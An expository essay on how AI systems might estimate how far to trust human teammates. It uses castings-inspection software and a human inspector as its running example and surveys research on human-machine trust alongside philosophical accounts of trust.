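# Can AI systems judge how far to trust the people they work with?

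## What trust between people and machines means

Researchers study trust between people and machines in human factors (the study of how people work with technology), in robotics and, more recently, in the design of teams that combine people with artificial intelligence. Most of this research is about whether a pilot, driver or doctor trusts an automated system, and whether the system deserves that trust. A smaller and newer body of research is about how a system might estimate whether a particular person can and will do a particular job, and when that person should have the final say. Both use terms from research on trust between people, especially at work, and some of those terms fit machines badly.

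Suppose a foundry uses both software and a human inspector to check its metal castings for cracks. The software estimates from an image how likely each casting is to be cracked, and the inspector looks at the same casting and calls it cracked or sound. They usually agree. When they disagree, a wrong decision either passes a cracked casting, which may break in use, or scraps a sound one, which wastes money. The foundry wants the software to work out, for each casting, whether to accept the inspector's judgement over its own estimate. Accepting the inspector's judgement in this way is called *deference*. To defer sensibly, the software needs an estimate of the inspector's *error rate*, the probability that this person misjudges a given kind of casting.

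### Two definitions of trust

Researchers most often borrow a definition of trust from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The party who trusts is the *trustor*, and the other is the *trustee*. The trustor expects the trustee to do a specific thing that matters to the trustor, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not it can watch or control what the trustee does.

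Vulnerability here means that the trustor has something important to lose. Mayer and colleagues also limit their definition to an identifiable trustee whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but does not trust the weather in this sense, because the farmer does not see the weather as acting with volition. This limit makes it awkward to call software a trustee. It is even more awkward to call software a trustor, because it is hard to say what software has to lose.

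Cooperation and predictability can resemble trust, but neither is the same as trust. An employee may cooperate smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any trick. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him enough to bring him any. In the foundry, an inspector who approves everything in the last half-hour of a shift would be easy to predict but a poor person to defer to at that hour. The European Union's expert group on AI uses the word more loosely. As quoted in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), the group lists predictability among the beliefs that make up trust, and uses the word for those beliefs, for the willingness to depend on someone, or for both.

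Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier research on what leads one person to trust another and reduced its long lists of factors to three. *Ability* is the set of skills that lets someone have influence in a specific domain. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. For example, a kind mentor who does not understand the company can harm a protégé's career. An able and upright mentor with no attachment to the protégé might hear of a mistake and use the information for the company's benefit. All three factors come in degrees and can vary separately.

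Ability is also specific to the task, so Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" must be followed by "Trust them to do what?" An inspector may be excellent at finding surface cracks but mediocre at finding flaws that show only as a faint shadow in the image. People also differ in how readily they trust strangers, a trait that Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust. Software that estimates how far to trust people faces a similar problem, because it needs a starting value for a new inspector.

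Nine years later, Lee and See (2004) gave the standard definition for machines in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people rely on automated systems too much or too little. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. They also adapted the grounds for trust to machines. The new grounds are performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it), which replaces benevolence. Lee and See recognise that purpose is the weakest of the substitutions, because automation has no intentions of its own and an operator who trusts its purpose is in effect trusting the designers.

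Lee and See place trust in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. The two definitions put trust at different steps in this sequence, though neither treats it as behaviour. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while defining it as a willingness to be vulnerable makes it an intention.

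### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Reliance* is acting in a way whose success depends on another, and it can occur with or without trust. Mayer and colleagues make the same distinction between trust and action in terms of risk. In their account, trusting someone carries no risk until the trustor acts on that trust, as when a supervisor hands an important account to an employee instead of keeping it. The trustor compares the level of trust with the risk perceived in the situation, and acts only if the trust is greater. A supervisor might therefore hand an employee a small account but keep a large one, with no change in their opinion of the employee.

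Other factors also affect whether people rely on what they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, and cases where switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. Operators' confidence in their own skill matters too. Reliance is therefore poor evidence of trust. If a programmer at the foundry wrote a rule that the inspector's verdict always stands, the software would rely on the inspector for every disputed casting without any estimate of how reliable the inspector is. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which adopts Lee and See's definition, criticizes many studies for treating trust as merely relying on or complying with another agent.

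*Trustworthiness* is the actual ability and willingness of the trustee, whether a person or a system, to do a given task, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Mayer and colleagues focused mostly on the trustor's perception of ability, benevolence and integrity, which can be wrong. For example, people may still trust an inspector with a fine reputation after failing eyesight has made the inspector untrustworthy.

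### Too much trust and too little

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the trustee's actual trustworthiness. Other names for the same idea include appropriate, warranted and justified trust, all of which are keywords in a systematic review by Mehrotra et al. (2024). Lee and See describe two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and leads to misuse, where people rely on the system when they should not. Distrust falls short of what the system can do and leads to disuse, where people reject help that would have benefited them.

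Lee and See's example of too much trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of too little trust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit of automation. The operators' unease was more than stubbornness. In the 1988 fieldwork that Lee and See draw on for this example, Shoshana Zuboff recorded a worker who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable once computerization had removed him from both. He had lost the evidence he had relied on, and the new system did not yet provide any that he could read as well.

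Calibration can fail in finer ways. Lee and See define *resolution* as how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity* as how closely it follows a particular function or moment. If the software held one average figure for the inspector across all castings and shifts, its trust would have low specificity. The figure could be accurate overall but misleading about faint internal flaws at the end of a night shift, which may be where the software and the inspector disagree. If its trust had low resolution, the software would rate a superb inspector and a careless one almost alike.

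Even perfect calibration does not guarantee a better result. The National Academies committee points to conflicting experimental findings and cites Chiou and Lee's (2021) explanation that calibration makes no difference when the person and the automation perform well and badly on the same cases. If the inspector and the software miss the same cracks, an exact estimate of the inspector's skill is of little use, because switching from one to the other catches no more cracks. The committee also cites the argument that a person may sensibly leave a task to a system that does it worse, if this frees the person for something more important.

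### Natural and artificial trust

The names for the two directions of trust come from robotics. *Artificial Trust as a Tool in Human-AI Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) credits the distinction to Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, who published a model of trust for human-robot teams in 2021. *Natural trust* is a human's trust in a machine or another person. *Artificial trust* is a machine's computed belief about how trustworthy a person or another agent is for a given task. Like Lee and See, Centeio Jorge and her co-authors separate trust from action, treating reliance as the behaviour that follows from this belief. The terms have since spread, and *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) uses both to review the field.

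Artificial trust consists of a *competence belief*, about whether the person can do the task, and a *willingness belief*, about whether they will. In the foundry, the inspector's competence depends on eyesight, training and experience with this kind of casting. Their willingness to look properly can depend on fatigue, boredom or a bonus for meeting the day's quota. Ability clearly informs the competence belief. Benevolence and integrity relate mainly to willingness, but the match is loose, because a tired inspector may have plenty of both and still not look properly.

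*Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the 1995 definition but adopts a narrower one that programmers can implement and researchers can measure, in which trust is one agent's perception of another's trustworthiness for a task. This keeps the belief about the other agent but drops the willingness to be vulnerable. Philosophers dispute whether what remains should be called "trust". For the foundry, the belief is useful whatever it is called, provided that it is accurate.

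Judging accurately how far to trust a person is hard for a machine because it has no direct access to anyone's skill or honesty. Centeio Jorge and colleagues call such hidden qualities *krypta*, and the outward signs from which an observer infers them *manifesta*. The inspector's past verdicts are manifesta, at least for castings that somebody later cut open to check for cracks. Which hidden qualities matter depends on the job. The 2024 chapter contrasts search and rescue, where integrity matters because a team member may have to make moral choices, with an assembly line, where ability may be enough. Casting inspection looks more like the assembly line, but integrity matters there too once the quota begins to affect what the inspector reports.

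A machine can trust too much or too little, just as a human can. In the chapter's example of driving a car, an agent that trusts an unskilled driver risks a crash, and one that distrusts a capable driver may leave the team to walk.

### What "asymmetry" can mean

Writers who call trust between people and machines asymmetric, or one-way, may be making quite different complaints.

One complaint is that research mostly studies trust in one direction. Mayer and colleagues said that their model ran from a given trustor to a given trustee and was not built to examine mutual trust. In *Computational Trust in Robotics*, Semeraro, Romeo and colleagues (2024) found that most current work in robotics studies what affects people's trust in the robot, and only a few works model the robot's trust in its user. This gap is in what researchers choose to study, so they could close it without changing any system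 in use.

Another complaint is about *trust asymmetry*, which, in the sense that matters for the castings software, means that designers measure and plan for the human's trust in the system while the system has no comparable estimate of the human. Lee and See observed that two people in a relationship of trust are each aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, and that no such mutual awareness exists between a person and a machine. A machine can monitor its users closely without removing the asymmetry. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), for instance, proposes robots that measure proxies for trust during a mission and adapt their behaviour to the result. Such a robot might track from minute to minute how far its teammates trust it without having any estimate of how well they can search a building.

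The last kind of asymmetry concerns authority and loss. An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), which Lee and See describe, shows that people are sensitive to it. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, which some of them believed was a second human operator. Among those who believed this, participants who thought others saw them as less trustworthy delegated more. Among those who knew the controller was automatic, how they thought others saw them made no difference. This may be because operators see responsibility as shared with a human partner but as theirs alone when the partner is a machine.

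Each of these asymmetries can occur without the others. The castings software might have an excellent estimate of the inspector's reliability while the inspector keeps the final say on every casting. It might also have the power to scrap castings over the inspector's objection without having any such estimate. The foundry can supply the missing estimate by recording the inspector's verdicts and checking some of them. The software would still have nothing to lose, because if a cracked casting fails, the harm falls on the customer, the foundry and perhaps the inspector. Since people bear that risk, they should decide how much authority the software has over it.

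## Does trust run only one way in the research?

Some researchers do model the machine's trust in the human, at least in robotics, although papers on artificial trust tend to open with the complaint that nearly all research concerns the human's trust in the machine. The best evidence is a systematic review by Vinanzi and colleagues of mathematical models of trust built for robots and software agents. In 40 of the 101 papers they kept, a machine estimates how far to trust a person. How much those 40 papers prove depends on how the reviewers chose them and how the models were tested.

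### How the reviewers chose their papers

The reviewers searched three databases for papers in English from 2013 to 2023 whose title, abstract or keywords contained "trust", "human", a term for a robot or autonomous agent, and either "architecture" or "model". They found 1,916 papers, and had 1,429 left after removing duplicates, reviews and early-access papers. They kept 438 after reading titles and abstracts, and 101 after a closer reading. Every reviewer voted on every paper at each stage, and they discussed split votes until all agreed.

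The reviewers included a paper only if it had a quantitative model of trust and an experiment that tested it. They dropped models that researchers had merely fitted to trust ratings from a finished user study, since those models had not helped a robot decide anything. They also dropped research on trustworthy systems, which is mostly about what leads people to trust a machine. That exclusion suited their purpose, but it removed work on people's trust in machines before they counted the papers. The final set therefore shows how people who build models of trust divide their effort, but not what share of all trust research is about human trust in machines.

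### What the count found

In this review, a robot uses a "natural trust" model to estimate how far a person trusts it, not how well the person works. Of the 101 papers, 51 model only natural trust, 40 model only artificial trust, and ten model both. Of the 50 papers that model artificial trust, 40 cover a robot's trust in humans and 12 cover its trust in other robots, including two that cover both.

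Seventeen of the 40 papers on trust in humans use the person's task performance as a model input, including all ten with two-way models. The most common technique across the review is a weighted sum. Suppose the castings software keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for the inspector. Each time somebody cuts open a casting, the new score is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the latest result, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. One mistake takes an inspector from 0.90 to 0.72, and a correct verdict then brings the score up to 0.776. The sum is easy to follow, which may be why modellers like it, but the score doesn't show how many castings it is based on.

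Models that use weighted sums are deterministic, which means they always give the same output for the same input and leave out uncertainty. Fifty-four papers use only deterministic models, and 28 use only probabilistic ones, which do represent uncertainty. Eight rely on machine learning, two on game theory, and nine on a mixture. All ten two-way models are deterministic, and six come from papers with Rahman or Saeidi as first author, so they are a narrow basis for general claims about mutual trust.

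Some of the robots do act on their estimates. In a simulation by Mahani and Wang (2017), a human and a robot each plan a path to a goal, and the robot decides whether to defer to the human's path based on its level of trust. In Vinanzi's own earlier work, a robot played a sticker-finding game with a human partner and distinguished helpers from tricksters by modelling what the partner knew and intended. That comes close to a belief about willingness, whereas most of the performance-based models deal with competence. The category is also broader than its name suggests, since it includes a system by Almohamade and colleagues (2021) whose trust score reflects whether the person working with an industrial robot is the expected user. Because this score checks identity, it could be low for an impostor who is very good at the job.

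### How well the models have been tested

Fifty-five of the 101 papers test their model only in computer simulation. Thirty use physical robots, mostly in laboratories, eight run studies in which people watch videos or work with simulations, and eight use more than one setting. In the simplest simulations, the researchers choose the trustee's characteristics by hand and see what trust value the model produces. A paper can therefore count as modelling trust in a person even though no person took part.

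The evaluation methods are a bigger problem. Around a quarter of the papers use trust to judge the model. When the robot is the trustor, this means using the value its own model computed. A fall in that value after a mistake shows that the formula works as designed, but not whether the person deserved the score, and calibration depends on that. Most other papers measure team performance, which is more useful, but they usually compare the system with a version that leaves trust out. Only two papers compared their model with other researchers' methods.

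In 2024, Semeraro and colleagues wrote that there were few models of a robot's trust in its user. Their paper was a preliminary version of this review and also covered 101 papers, but it did not count them by direction. Two years later, the same four researchers described the amount of work on artificial trust as comparable to that on natural trust. Both descriptions can be right, because the 2024 paper compared these models with all research on trust between people and robots, while the later review compared them with other mathematical models. The field has also grown, from three qualifying papers in 2013 to 19 in 2023.

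### Trust within whole teams

Research on teams is more lopsided. *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), the trust chapter of a National Academies committee report, asks researchers to look beyond reliance and study how trust develops over repeated dealings between two parties, and then across networks of them. One tool it recommends is the *situation structure*, a small table of each party's choices and the outcome of every combination. In the foundry, the inspector can examine a casting closely or glance at it, and the software can accept the verdict or request a second look. Accepting a verdict based on a glance may let a cracked casting through, while questioning a careful one wastes time.

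To choose the software's move from such a table, one needs some idea of what the inspector is likely to do. Yet none of the chapter's six research objectives is about how a system should estimate a person's reliability. The committee comes closest when it discusses *responsivity*, the degree to which automation adapts to the person and the situation. It suggests this may include the ability to observe and direct human teammates.

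*Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that does cover every direction. It treats each team member, human or artificial, as both trustor and trustee. Its example is a team of two people and two AI agents. Each member judges the other three, which makes 12 one-way judgements. Only four of these are a person's judgement of an AI agent, the kind that most studies measure. Another four are an AI agent's judgement of a person, two are between the people and two are between the agents.

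Members also form beliefs about pairs within the team, including pairs they do not belong to, and about the team as a whole. In a team of four, each member's views of the six pairs add 24 relations and their views of the whole team add four more, bringing the total to 40. These extra relations can matter in practice. If a nurse distrusts an AI teammate, a doctor who works with both may come to trust it less. Ulfert and her co-authors also imagine an emergency after a night shift, when the AI agent has to estimate which nurses are still fit to do their tasks. The foundry software has to make much the same estimate about a tired inspector.

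All this is theory, set out as propositions for others to test. Ulfert and colleagues searched psychology and computer science databases for peer-reviewed work published between 2000 and 2021. They found 186 articles and kept four that dealt with mutual trust or trust in the whole team. Two of the four were theoretical, including one by Ulfert and Georganta. The other two were experiments, and both measured team trust through the perceptions of a human member. The search left out studies that looked only at an AI agent's trust in a human, so it is not evidence that those are rare. It does suggest that research on mutual trust had hardly begun by 2021.

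### Why the imbalance arose

The usual explanation is that researchers saw automation as a tool. The National Academies committee links the focus on reliance to a 1950s approach in which designers divided the work into fixed roles for person and machine. If the machine just does its assigned job, researchers are left to study whether the person will use it. The counts by type of robot in the review by Vinanzi and colleagues fit this explanation quite well. A paper can appear in more than one row, or on both sides.

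| Type of robot | Papers with the robot as trustor | Papers with the robot as trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial robots | 3 | 12 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 0 | 7 |
| Mobile robots | 6 | 13 |
| Robot arms | 14 | 12 |
| Humanoids | 5 | 4 |
| Unspecified agents | 20 | 28 |

A person who supervises a drone decides how much control to give it, so researchers model that person's trust. A robot arm that shares a workbench depends on what the worker does next, and researchers model trust in each direction about equally often in that setting. They seem to study the trust of whichever side depends on the other. But viewing the machine as a tool doesn't justify leaving its side out, because even the castings software, which is clearly a tool, needs to estimate how far to trust the inspector when it has to settle a disagreement.

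The tool view also leaves out a field in which software has long done the trusting. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers on multi-agent systems build software agents that assess how reliable other software agents are, and some of the work it cites dates from 2004. Organisational psychologists study trust in human teams, and specialists in human-computer interaction study people's trust in AI. According to the paper, these three fields often do not communicate. A machine's trust in a person falls outside all three. The lack of communication seems to explain why this gap lasted better than the tool view does, although the evidence comes from discussions at three workshops and nobody has measured the effect.

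Another possible reason is that people are responsible for the outcome. If the inspector answers for the casting, the software's assessment of the inspector may seem irrelevant. The reviewers do not offer this as a cause, but they raise the related question of whether a car that detects signs of impaired driving should be allowed to cut off manual control. But software can estimate how reliable someone is without having any authority over them. It could tell the inspector that they tend to miss faint internal flaws, or suggest a second opinion. A foundry that is liable for failed castings has more reason to want to know the inspector's error rate. Responsibility may better explain why people are uneasy about being scored. The reviewers call for consent, protection of personal data, and trust assessments that the person can contest.

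The remaining explanation is that people's trust is easier to measure. Researchers can give people a questionnaire after almost any session and compare the scores, and the reviewers attribute the popularity of natural trust models partly to this ease of testing. A machine cannot usefully fill in a questionnaire, and Ulfert and her co-authors add that nobody knows how to compare a person's average rating with a percentage computed by an AI agent. This convenience probably explains much of what gets published, but researchers can test a machine's trust in a person by using cases with known answers and checking the machine's estimate against the person's actual record. This is harder at work than in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the task and usually has the answers already. In the foundry, getting each answer uses up a casting.

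### What a count of papers leaves out

The four sources that describe this gap are connected. The preliminary review appeared at one of the workshops that Tielman and her co-authors report on. Carolina Centeio Jorge co-wrote both that report and the team framework, and she gave early comments on the 2026 review. The complaint may still be right, but the sources' agreement is weaker evidence than if four separate groups had reached the same view.

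The review's search also stopped at the end of 2023. The review discusses large language models only as an opportunity for future research, so its figures provide little information about the AI agents that companies have introduced since.

Most of all, the count depends on the words researchers use. The search would have missed a paper on the castings software that discussed error rates instead of trust, or a classifier instead of an agent. Research on learning to defer, where a model decides which cases to pass to a person, addresses much the same problem under another name, and some machines already monitor their operators without anyone describing this as trust. The 40 papers are therefore a minimum for how often researchers have tried to make a machine judge a person. They are a poor guide to how often it has worked, since many of them never compared the machine's estimate with what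 the person could do.

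## Can a system without emotions trust anyone?

Researchers who give a robot a trust score for its human partner use the word "trust" without much hesitation. Much of the philosophy of trust gives a reason to object. A machine can rely on a person, the objection goes, but it cannot trust one. The argument takes four steps:

1. Trust is more than reliance.
2. What it adds is an attitude towards the other person, such as optimism about their goodwill or a readiness to feel betrayed.
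3. A system without emotions has no such attitude.
4. Such a system can therefore rely on people but never trust them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and most philosophers accept that trust is more than reliance. The claim about attitudes is much weaker, because philosophers have proposed several other things that trust might add to reliance, and some of them involve no feeling. On those accounts, a lack of emotion does not stop the castings software from trusting the inspector, though other things might, such as having nothing to lose.

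### Betrayal and disappointment

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier pointed out that people can go on relying on others they no longer trust. In her example, somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy there, and count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. Baier thinks trust differs from mere reliance because it involves relying on other people's good will towards us, which these customers no longer do. As a first approximation, she defines trust as accepted vulnerability to ill will that is possible but not expected.

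Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by how people can be affected when things go wrong. People who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his routine and not on any good will towards them.

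Suppose the inspector falls behind on the quota and passes twenty castings without looking at them. The software accepts all twenty verdicts unchecked, and one casting later breaks. A colleague who had vouched for the inspector would feel let down. The software, if it keeps the weighted score described earlier, only lowers the inspector's score when somebody enters the result. If it scored its camera the same way, one wrong reading caused by a smear on the lens would lower the camera's score by the same amount. Because the software responds to both failures in the same way, by Baier's test it was only relying on the inspector and the camera.

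The test is whether the trustor would have grounds to feel let down, even if they wouldn't actually feel that way. Baier allows for unconscious trust, and someone who shrugs off a friend's broken promise may still have trusted the friend. The software fails the test because it would have no such grounds, whereas an even-tempered manager would have them without getting upset.

Richard Holton gave feeling a more central role. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry explains, his 1994 theory says that a trustor takes a "participant stance", treating the other as a person responsible for their actions and not as an object. A trustor who takes this stance is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails and grateful if they come through. Holton imagines a rock climber who can take either a rope or a partner's hand and thinks them equally reliable. The climber still has a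 reason to prefer the hand, because trusting the partner advances their relationship a little. Software choosing between the inspector and a second camera has no such reason. It would pick whichever had the lower error rate, and if the rates were equal, its choice would be arbitrary.

Karen Jones (1996) described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, and the expectation that they will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. She wrote that this optimism also "restricts the inferences we will make" about what the other person is likely to do (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A manager who trusts the inspector and sees them leave early will assume there was a good reason. Such assumptions help people get along, but they also make the manager easier to fool.

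The three accounts differ in how far trust depends on emotion. Reliance on good will could be a matter of belief. Jones called trust an affective attitude, but her optimism works largely by slanting how a trustor interprets evidence, and software can have a slant. Only Holton includes a feeling in the definition, and he requires just a readiness to feel it. The inference that a system without emotions lacks the attitude of trust is therefore solid on Holton's account but open to dispute on the other two.

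### Trust without good will or betrayal

Other philosophers have attacked all three accounts. People seem to trust strangers without assuming that the strangers have any goodwill towards them in particular. A confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Similarly, scheduling software that learns which employees never refuse an extra shift, and assigns them every extra shift, would depend on their good nature, but nobody would call that trust. Jones later gave up the goodwill account because she came to think that "goodwill" leaves out too much if it means friendly feeling, and means little more than having some positive motive if it also covers conscientiousness and the like.

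Betrayal has also been disputed as a defining mark of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes philosophers for quoting Baier for decades while ignoring the half of her sentence about being let down. A goalkeeper trusts a defender to cover the near post. If the defender fails, the goalkeeper may feel let down, but it would be absurd to call that feeling betrayal. The same goes for a stranger who tells you the wrong time, or an author who misses a journal's deadline. But if the author finishes the article and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may well feel betrayed. The paper attributes this to a breach of loyalty, which only some relationships require. In later work with Jacopo Domenicucci, Holton also moved away from his early emphasis on betrayal.

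The paper proposes to define trust in terms of joint enterprise instead of betrayal. To trust someone, on this account, is to rely on them within a joint enterprise, where the trustor does their own part and success depends on the other person doing theirs. Kant and his neighbours had no joint enterprise, so the neighbours were not trusting him. A climber who grabs the hand of a partner they consider unreliable, because there is nothing else to hold, is trusting the partner at that moment despite a general attitude of distrust. The account defines trusting behaviour first and explains the attitude of trust as a disposition to behave that way.

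By this definition, the software may well be able to trust the inspector, since both have parts in the same inspection, the result depends on each part, and no feeling is required. The paper remarks in passing that only people trust, but the definition does not obviously support this. It would if only people could work together, but the paper does not explain how working together differs from working separately towards the same end. The conveyor belt also has a part in the process and depends on the inspector, and the software may be no more a collaborator than the belt is. To distinguish them, one would have to show that the software has something like a grasp of the shared task and of what each side is supposed to contribute.

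Katherine Hawley's account requires even less of the trustor. For her, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive. If her partner came to count on her cooking dinner every night, but she had never committed to it, he would be relying on her without trusting her. The commitment can come with a role, and it can be to someone other than the trustor. An inspector who takes a job at a foundry commits to the foundry to examine every casting, so the software would not have to be something people can make promises to. It would need a record of what the inspector has committed to do and a prediction of whether they will do it. It is fair to ask whether such a record amounts to a belief, but that question is not about emotions.

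Unlike the weighted score, Hawley's account also separates the inspector from the lens, because a lens has no commitments. The software could react differently to a verdict that the inspector gave without looking than to an honest mistake about a faint flaw. But the account may count too much as distrust. Jason D'Cruz describes a financier who buys insurance that pays out if borrowers default. The financier thinks the borrowers are committed to repaying and does not rely on them to do it, so on Hawley's account he distrusts them. That seems wrong, because he is only placing a bet. Software that predicts which inspectors will skip castings, and sends their work elsewhere, looks similar to the financier. Andrew Kirton objects that the account leaves out some cases of trust. He describes an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers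 first, since the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats, and he felt betrayed when they followed it.

The financier lacks an interest in whether people do as they should. Margaret Urban Walker and others treat this interest as part of trust by distinguishing two kinds of expectation. A predictive expectation is about what someone will do, while a normative one is about what they ought to do, so that the trustor holds them responsible if they fail. The software's error rate is purely predictive. Someone could program it to send a reprimand after a skipped casting, but the person who wrote that rule, not the software, would be holding the inspector responsible.

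Israel (2025), in *Navigating Vagueness*, treats the object of trust as the rules that make up a relationship rather than particular actions, in order to cover situations that nobody spelled out in advance. If a casting shows a discoloration that is not in the manual, a good inspector sets it aside and calls a metallurgist. The foundry trusted the inspector to do something like that without ever having mentioned it. Baier illustrates the related point that discretion has limits with a babysitter who paints the nursery purple. He means well, but nobody entrusted him with the decor. Software that stores only "cracked" or "sound" for each casting cannot represent either case because its model of the inspector's job is too simple, and emotions would not fix that.

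### Accounts on which the software can trust

Some theories define trust in a way that suits machines. The encyclopedia entry groups the sociologist Diego Gambetta with writers who focus on how likely the other person is to be motivated to act as hoped. On this view, trusting someone means judging that the risk of relying on them is low. The software therefore trusts the inspector if it accepts a verdict unchecked because it puts the inspector's error rate at 2 percent for that kind of casting. If it accepts the verdict because a programmer wrote a rule that the inspector's verdict always prevails, it isn't trusting anyone, since it hasn't judged the risk.

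This simple answer also implies that the software trusts its camera in just the same sense. Jones and others criticise such theories for making no attempt to separate trust from reliance. This omission may not matter much to someone who builds inspection systems, since the foundry wants to know how often each source is wrong. But it means that the theory rejects the opening premise of the argument against machine trust rather than rebutting the argument itself.

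On Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" view, trustworthy people want to keep up their relationship with the trustor, and for that reason make the trustor's interests part of their own. The inspector wants to keep the job, and so has a reason to care whether cracked castings get through. But the inspector has taken on the foundry's interests, not the software's, so if Hardin is right, the software at most helps the foundry decide whether to trust the inspector. His view has a well-known difficulty, which the encyclopedia illustrates with an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around for his sexual daydreams. He wants to keep the relationship going and behaves reliably, yet the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. A system that learns only from behaviour would rate him highly and never find out what was wrong.

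Most computer scientists who write about artificial trust follow Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who explain trust in terms of the trustor's beliefs and goals. An agent has a goal, believes that another agent can and will do what the goal requires, and so delegates the task. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, adopt this approach and add that outside conditions can affect both beliefs. In the foundry, a failing lamp over the inspection bench might cause a skilled and conscientious inspector to make mistakes. Software that blamed the inspector for these mistakes would trust them too little, even after someone replaced the lamp.

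On this account, unchecked acceptance is trust when it results from such beliefs and serves such a goal. The software's goals and beliefs are simple compared with a person's, but the theory requires only that they play the right role in producing the decision. Centeio Jorge and her co-authors claim only to approach trust "from a functional perspective", and they concede in a footnote that a machine's computed assessment differs from the human phenomenon of trust. A philosopher who agrees with Baier could accept that software has artificial trust in this sense, since people also assess the trustworthiness of those they have not yet decided to trust.

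Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher of technology, has treated trust between artificial agents as a property of a relation such as delegation. One agent can hand a task to another and supervise every step, or hand it over and turn to something else. On this account, we can identify trust by how the agent delegates, without looking for a feeling in it. If the account were applied to the inspector, who is not an artificial agent, unchecked acceptance would clearly show trust and constant double-checking would clearly show its absence.

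The same idea appears in philosophical work that isn't about machines. C. Thi Nguyen calls trust an "unquestioning attitude", and Arnon Keren's *Trust and belief* (2014) analyses it in terms of *preemptive reasons*, which are reasons to set other reasons aside. If you trust a doctor's diagnosis, you stop weighing your own guesses rather than weighing the diagnosis along with them. This fits with the encyclopedia entry's observation that, past a certain point, the more closely someone watches and constrains another person, the less they trust them.

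Whether the software trusts the inspector depends on how it is programmed. Suppose one version combines its own estimate with the inspector's verdict, giving the verdict a weight of 0.7 and its own estimate a weight of 0.3, and scraps any casting that scores above 0.25. The inspector calls a casting sound, which counts as zero. If the software estimates a 60 percent chance of a crack, the score is 0.18 and the casting passes. If it estimates 95 percent, the score is 0.285 and the casting is scrapped. Another version sets its own estimate aside once the inspector has given a verdict, and passes the casting in both cases. Only this second version trusts the inspector in Keren's sense, because the first still weighs the verdict against its own estimate, however much weight it gives the verdict.

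If the rule is that the inspector always wins, the software has no means of questioning a verdict. It behaves like a trusting colleague, but it seems odd to credit it with an unquestioning attitude. The account fits best when the software could check a verdict and has a reason not to. On this account, the foundry also has a problem, because it can learn the inspector's error rate only by checking some of the verdicts. Each check suspends trust a little, but without any checks the trust would have no basis. The foundry could let the software accept verdicts unchecked during the working day and have somebody else cut open a random sample at the end of the week.

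### Does the software have anything at stake?

On nearly every account so far, a trustor must be vulnerable, which does not require emotion. A person who feels very little can still lose a house. Baier analyses trust as a relation between a trustor, a trusted person and something the trustor cares about, which the trusted person could harm. The foundry cares about its money, its reputation and the safety of whoever uses the castings. It is hard to find anything the software cares about that someone it trusted could harm.

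Having a goal doesn't show that the software has anything to lose by trusting an inspector. Engineers often train such software by giving it a numerical penalty for each wrong decision, and a careless inspector can cause it to incur more penalties. But a penalty is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the program. It is a loss for the software only if it makes the software worse off, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that it does. The owner is worse off when a cracked casting gets through, and chose the penalty to reflect this.

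People regularly trust others with things that are not theirs, but they can still have something of their own at stake. A hospital administrator who gives a surgeon a full operating list is trusting the surgeon with other people's lives. The administrator cares about the patients, or at least has to answer for what happens to them. The software neither cares about the foundry nor has to answer for what happens to it, so when it relies on the inspector, it passes on the foundry's risk without bearing any of it. The foundry is vulnerable, and its managers accept that vulnerability when they choose how low the error rate must be before a verdict goes unchecked. The software supplies the estimate on which they act.

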